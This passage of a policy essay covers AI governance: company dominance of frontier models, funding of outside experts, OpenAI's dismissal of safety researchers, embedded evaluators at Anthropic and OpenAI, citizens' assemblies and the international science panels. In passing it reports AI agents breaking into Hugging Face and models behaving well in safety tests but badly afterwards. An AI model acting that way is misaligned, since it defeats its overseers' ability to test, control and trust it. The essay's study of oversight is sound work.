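The survey offers less guidance on frontier models. Its questions do not cover outside audits, incident reports or government approval before release, the main subjects of the recent bills. Support for open-source models could even be a reason to oppose some safety rules, as it was when scientists argued over SB 1047. Pacing the Frontier, the statement by 1,300 AI company employees, does not make up for this, because it cannot show how many of their colleagues declined to sign.

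### Who has the models and the computers

Epoch AI, a research group, identified 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies alone made 87 of them (91.6 percent), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Companies and universities made five together, and universities alone made one. Epoch AI selects models by hand for qualities such as performance and historical importance, so the count doesn't cover all AI research, but it shows how rarely universities now build the kind of model that frontier laws cover.

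Companies also produce the models trained with the most computing power. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, mainly because large cloud companies are building data centres. At that rate, a university that kept the same computers for three years would end up with about one thirty-sixth of its original share of world capacity.

Outsiders also have trouble studying what companies build. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without the code used to train them, and several leading companies no longer publish the size of their models or of their training data.

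More new AI PhDs are going into academia. Stanford HAI reports that of the 442 in the United States and Canada who took jobs in the three main sectors in 2024, 288 (65 percent) joined companies, down from 77 percent in 2022. The number entering academia rose from 79 to 145 over those two years, while the number joining companies rose by only eight. If this continues, there will be more independent scientists to consult, but they will still need access to the models.

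Employers may affect what scientists say in public more than what they think. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 43 percent of researchers in industry and 47 percent in universities thought companies should train AI only on work whose creators had given explicit permission. Industry researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. But similar shares of both groups agreed that computer scientists are best placed to understand the risks, so Chehadé's confidence in scientists appears to be common among scientists.

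### Who pays the experts outside companies

Company money also reaches people who don't work for AI companies. In ten of the 17 policy interviews described in the previous section, interviewees mentioned influence through universities and researchers. According to Quartz, the AI Index's partners include Google and OpenAI, and people who work at AI companies help write it. Despite this support, the Index named both companies among those that had stopped disclosing basic facts about their models. A sponsor's influence would be harder to detect if it led researchers to avoid certain questions.

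Critics raise a similar concern about philanthropists who fear that AI could cause extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts had received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and that some researchers thought the effective altruism movement might have influenced the framing of the survey's questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said more people were reconsidering whether effective altruism should "set the agenda for the AI industry". O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey treated AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future.

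The criticism is more convincing about the survey's questions than about its answers. A funder worried about extinction is more likely to pay for a survey that asks about it, but at least half of the respondents put the chance at 5 percent or less. Defenders of such funding can also argue that a foundation sells no models, so it does not profit from weak safety rules as a developer might.

Some foundations also pay for fellowships that put technical specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Legislators with few technical staff may badly need the help. But a funder that selects fellows partly for their views on AI risk could affect which dangers those offices take seriously, even if it never asks a fellow to support a bill. Publishing who pays each fellow and how the programme chooses them would help others judge whether this is happening.

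### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for its developer, and they may lose their jobs if they discuss it with outsiders. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) cites an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

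The three denied wrongdoing. They said OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an open letter, they warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied firing the researchers over their safety concerns.

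The public cannot judge who is right without seeing the disputed information. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking, especially if they are unsure which conversations the policies allow.

Whistleblower laws solve only part of this problem. California's SB 53 protects employees who handle safety risks when they report serious dangers. But a researcher who wants an outside colleague's opinion on a puzzling test result is not making a formal report, and may not yet know whether there is any danger.

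### Letting evaluators in

Companies could also bring in outside experts. Evaluators used to mainly test finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, and its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage during internal use, and some risks depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

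In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised such access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon did the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR's terms at Anthropic are broader than Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
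|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Meant to be ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Limited to agreed questions about whether models subvert control |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
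| Publishing | No company veto, but some redactions | Public reports, with possible redactions and delays |

Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, that Anthropic can require redactions to what METR publishes only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

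Assessors embedded at OpenAI can publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly was an essential part of the deal. Transluce has only six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

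Critics said OpenAI had given less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge.

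### What the public got to read

METR published its first major assessment under the new arrangement on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying this would keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

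That is a reasonable concern for safety as well as for business, since publishing a faster way to build AI could speed up everyone. But it means readers have to trust METR's judgement on most of the evidence. METR did list which important findings it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Redactions had mattered much less to the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

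METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In an August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. A confidential version of the report put the central estimate just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but only readers of the private report could have known how close the estimate was to two.

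### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the organization takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free access to their models. Similarly, members of the EU's Scientific Panel may not work for AI providers.

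Financial rules don't cover friendships or shared workplaces. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. But few people have the skills to evaluate frontier models, and many of them know one another, so excluding everyone with a friend at a developer might leave a team that could not do the job.

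METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report is some evidence that those ties have not silenced it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. A right to publish without a veto does not address the second objection. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The SAFE AI proposal in Congress would come closer to the bank model by putting government evaluators inside AI companies.

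## Should experts advise or decide?

An evaluator with full access to a model can estimate how dangerous it is. Someone still has to decide how much danger is too much, and that is the best reason not to put scientists in charge of the rules. Scientists would still have plenty of work measuring and explaining risks, though the main international panels that advise on AI have had little visible effect on law so far.

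### What technologists don't know

In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) argued that American officials had handed AI policy to technologists. He counted only four people with nontechnical backgrounds among the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee. Representative Ted Lieu wanted a new agency to write AI rules partly because he thought legislators "lack the necessary knowledge".

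Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist, agrees that the government needs more technical staff. But he objects that people who know how a model works may know little about its effects on wages, copyright or schools. He counts Silicon Valley executives as technologists, so part of his complaint is about industry influence.

Mittelsteadt's main example is the National AI Research Resource Task Force. Congress created it in 2020 to study shared computing power and data for researchers and students, and required its 12 members to be technical experts. The Biden administration added an economist and a nontechnical policy specialist to help them. Mittelsteadt thinks economists should have had a larger role, because the main question was whether the cost of computing keeps people outside large companies from innovating. By his count, the task force spent two paragraphs of a 104-page report on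 that question, and much of the rest on how to run the resource. He cites market research suggesting that computing costs are usually not a substantial barrier to entry.

His criticism is only partly fair. Congress had asked for both a judgement on whether to build the resource and a plan for building it, so the long chapters on design were part of the job. Two paragraphs would still be little support for the judgement.

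Mittelsteadt's evidence about barriers to entry also doesn't fit this case well. A start-up can enter the market by renting access to another company's model, but a university scientist who wants to study how developers train frontier models needs computers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The task force was probably right about the problem for frontier research, even if it argued it badly. Mittelsteadt concedes that the resource may be a good idea, and he names no recommendation that an economist would have changed.

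Asilomar is a better example of a blind spot. The biologists there designed safety rules without consulting enough experts on infection, as Fredrickson later admitted. But the missing people were also scientists, so the remedy was to consult a wider range of experts.

Mittelsteadt wants something similar for AI. He thinks Congress should not require technical qualifications for leaders of AI bodies, and he wants to train more generalist officials. The State Department, for example, was testing assignments in which diplomats study one technology for several years, which may improve their chances of promotion.

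### Who chooses the acceptable risk?

Even a perfectly balanced group of experts could not settle how much risk people should accept. In October 2026 Sam Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI (Linford, 2026, *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*). He is weighing some people's losses against others' gains. Democratic critics of rule by experts argue that the public, or the people it elects, should make such judgements.

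Companies now make many of the decisions about acceptable risk. California's SB 53 and the European Code of Practice both let each developer choose the level of risk at which it will act. Taking that choice away from companies doesn't require giving it to scientists.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore would involve citizens' assemblies, whose members are picked by lot to reflect the wider population. They hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed using these assemblies for AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, applies the idea to how fast companies should develop frontier models.

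### Why rivals don't slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI models to improve more slowly, and Altman agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang doubt that such agreement is enough, because each company fears that its competitors will keep racing, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same about each other.

They compare the problem to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who expects others to leave will settle for the hare. The table shows a version for two AI companies, with invented values for the first company's gains.

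| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival slows down. The company's expected payoff is 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Slowing down is better if *p* is more than two-thirds. Two companies that both want to slow down may still race because neither is confident enough that the other will slow down.

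Landemore and Tang conclude that AI companies and governments need assurance that everyone is slowing down more than they need a world authority to force them to. That assurance would require a way to verify the slowdown and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators inside the companies can do some of the checking, but the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

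Landemore and Tang's argument depends on the numbers in the table. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the company could expect 2 + 3*p* from racing, which is more than the 4*p* it could expect from slowing down, whatever the rival does. Assurance would then be useless, and only enforcement could slow the race. Landemore and Tang think a lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because an unsafe model could ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that thinks such a disaster is very unlikely would disagree. Landemore and Tang's case for a citizens' assembly therefore relies on an estimate of risk that scientists still dispute.

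The assembly also could not see for itself what happens inside a data centre, so it would have to rely on evaluators for its facts and on governments or companies to carry out its decision. Random selection would protect it from some kinds of pressure, but it is not obvious that the Chinese and US governments would both trust its members.

### Giving the public a say quickly

*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers around the world have held more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies. Its lead writer runs DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, but the paper accepts that they are slow, expensive and hard to expand.

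In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a three-stage process meant to solve the problem of speed. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of users what they want AI to do and never do, and produce a draft statement within months. Smaller groups would then discuss it online. National assemblies, and eventually a global one, could amend or replace the result. She compares the final document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

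The fastest stage has the most obvious conflict of interest, because companies would collect and summarise the public's views on their own products. Landemore admits this and cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that leading models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She hopes the later stages would correct the first, but the first draft could still determine which questions people discuss.

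Companies have tried consulting the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a model should follow, and the resulting model was less biased than the standard one in some areas. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. But a small internal team wrote the new principles Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts. Anthropic was free to stop consulting the public, and nobody outside the company could object on the public's behalf.

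An essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* project makes the same point about governments, arguing that participants gain little influence unless an institution commits to using what they produce. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute criticizes researchers for focusing too much on temporary assemblies and too little on the lasting groups through which citizens act together. A union or campaign group can keep pressing a government for years after an assembly has disbanded.

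### What people can judge without help

Supporters of expert leadership can reply that neither citizens nor legislators can judge technical claims unaided. For example, according to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish safety tests from real use, so a model may behave well in a test and badly afterwards. A legislator who sees only a good test result may not know to ask about this. Whoever picks the evidence and witnesses for an assembly can therefore steer it without lying.

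This is a good argument for giving decision makers independent advice and letting them watch experts who disagree question one another. It is a weaker argument for letting experts decide, since a jury can hear expert witnesses and still reach the verdict itself.

The public has little faith in the present decision makers either. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 62 percent of American adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. Among the AI experts surveyed, the figures were only slightly lower, at 53 and 55 percent. Neither question asked whether people would prefer scientists to set the rules, so the answers don't show support for that. Demand for regulation has since grown, but who should regulate remains an open question, according to *Citizens'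 Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026).

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England wanted a shared account of the science, and the United Kingdom commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Each draft of the second edition went through these stages:

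1. A team of more than 30 writers drafted the chapters, and outside specialists commented on them.
2. An Expert Advisory Panel reviewed the combined draft. So did senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
3. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio took final responsibility.

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel. Canada chose its chief science adviser and Brazil chose a university professor, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members*. Panel members could not veto any of the report's text. The procedures ask contributors to seek consensus but allow the report to note dissenting views, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory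 panel and principles and procedures* (2024).

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may choose rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The evidence was strong for some dangers, such as criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks, but for others it consisted mostly of laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Twelve companies published or updated safety plans in 2025, though most risk management was still voluntary.

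Bengio and colleagues also wrote that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. OpenAI and Anthropic did regain control after their agents' break-ins that summer, so the statement was not exactly wrong, but it was less reassuring by August than in February. The report's evidence dated from before December 2025. The team had published two shorter updates between the first and second editions, and publishing that often probably suits this subject better than once a year.

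The International AI Safety Report's effect on law is hard to document. The report makes no policy recommendations, by design, so legislators have no proposed clauses to copy. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page presents it as scientific information to support policymaking.

The international report's clearest connection to rules is through the people who worked on it. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, from its writing group, were also lead writers of the report that Newsom commissioned in California. Bengio and Bommasani helped draft the European Code. They could use the same evidence in California and Europe, but they might have done so without the international report.

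The 2026 list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final one. The government with the most power over leading AI companies therefore had not publicly committed to the findings.

### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates, according to a UN (2026) announcement. They come from every region and serve as individuals, not as representatives of governments or employers. Bengio chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

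The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel as having a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". The panel gathers evidence, and the UN's 193 member states discuss policy at a separate yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Fudan University (2026) describes the panel and the Dialogue as complementary and says the next meeting is in May 2027.

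The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first dialogue in Geneva. It warned that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing abilities, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The panel covers more topics than the International AI Safety Report, including the environment, human rights, culture and child safety. That gives more countries a reason to read its work but leaves less room for questions about frontier models.

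The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was less restrained than the panel's mandate, telling governments at the launch, "Do not wait" (UN, 2026). This is a sensible division of labour, in which scientists can act as what Pielke calls honest brokers and describe the evidence, while a politician argues for action and takes the criticism.

In September twenty countries and the European Union asked the UN for a watchdog that could check compliance with AI rules (Linford, 2026, *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier*). The United States and China did not join. The timing is weak evidence of the panel's influence, because the request came less than three months after the panel's report but also followed that summer's break-ins by AI agents. Days after the request, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" global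 AI rules (Linford, 2026, *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists*).

### Would government approval make the science matter more?

*The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists* argues that on global issues "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance". The two AI panels are usually compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives governments much more control over its conclusions than either of them does.

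Scientists write the IPCC's long reports and draft a short summary of each for policymakers. Government delegates then meet the scientists, usually for about a week, and approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, but governments can insist on leaving out a true statement that embarrasses them. In 2014, for example, they removed charts of emissions by countries' income level from a summary, though the charts stayed in the longer documents, which fewer politicians read.

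In return, a government that has approved each sentence finds it harder to dismiss the findings as foreign or biased. But approval doesn't guarantee support. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but at climate talks in Poland that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" it.

Line-by-line approval would also work poorly for AI. The IPCC takes several years to complete a full assessment, and a statement about AI can become outdated in a few months. If the International AI Safety Report had needed consensus, American officials could have blocked or weakened it. They declined to support it, but it was still published in full.

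The article is right that good science can be politically irrelevant. Lawfare notes that the G7 group of rich democracies has scaled back its safety concerns in favour of messages about prosperity, even as evidence of several risks has grown. But experts' independence from government is not obviously the cause. Truman's advisers on the hydrogen bomb held official positions, and he still overruled them. Governments soon followed the advice of the ozone treaty's engineers because they needed it, having already agreed to cut the chemicals and review the limits at fixed intervals. AI panels might gain more from a similar commitment from governments than from letting diplomats edit their wording.

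Governments could, for instance, agree to reconsider their rules for frontier models within three months of each new assessment and to publish their reasons if they change nothing. The scientists would keep control of each assessment's text.

### Dividing the work

Citizens' assemblies are useful before and after a crisis, but not during one, according to Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. An assembly could say in advance what society values and how much risk it will bear, and later judge whether officials acted accordingly. It would be too slow to handle an escaped model, and its members might not be allowed to see sensitive information. Combined with what has worked elsewhere, that suggests this division:

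| Job | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Choose the acceptable level of risk | Elected legislators, after hearing from a citizens' assembly |
| Design the tests and estimate the risk | Independent experts from several fields, with technical help from companies |
| Stop a dangerous release | A named official, with a court able to review the decision quickly |
| Judge how officials performed | Legislators and an assembly, using the experts' published findings |

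The line between advising and deciding is less clear in practice because the questions put to experts often involve value judgements. The FDA asks its drug committees whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and answering requires both a medical estimate and a view about how much harm is worth accepting. Under an AI law, experts could estimate the likely benefits and harms separately, and officials who answer to voters could then weigh them against each other.

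Legislators would also have to say what happens when experts disagree. Suppose a law allows a release only if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. One team of evaluators estimates the chance at 1 in 50,000, and another at 1 in 2,000. If the developer must prove that the model is safe, the official should probably block the release, but if the government must prove that the model is dangerous, the release may go ahead. The science is the same in both cases, so the law should specify who carries the burden of proof.

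Officials should have to explain why they reject expert advice. The European AI Office doesn't have to say why it has closed a warning from its Scientific Panel. Requiring it to publish its reasons, with any dangerous details removed, would make the power to close warnings harder to misuse. Voters would also know that the experts had raised a concern, even if officials rejected it.
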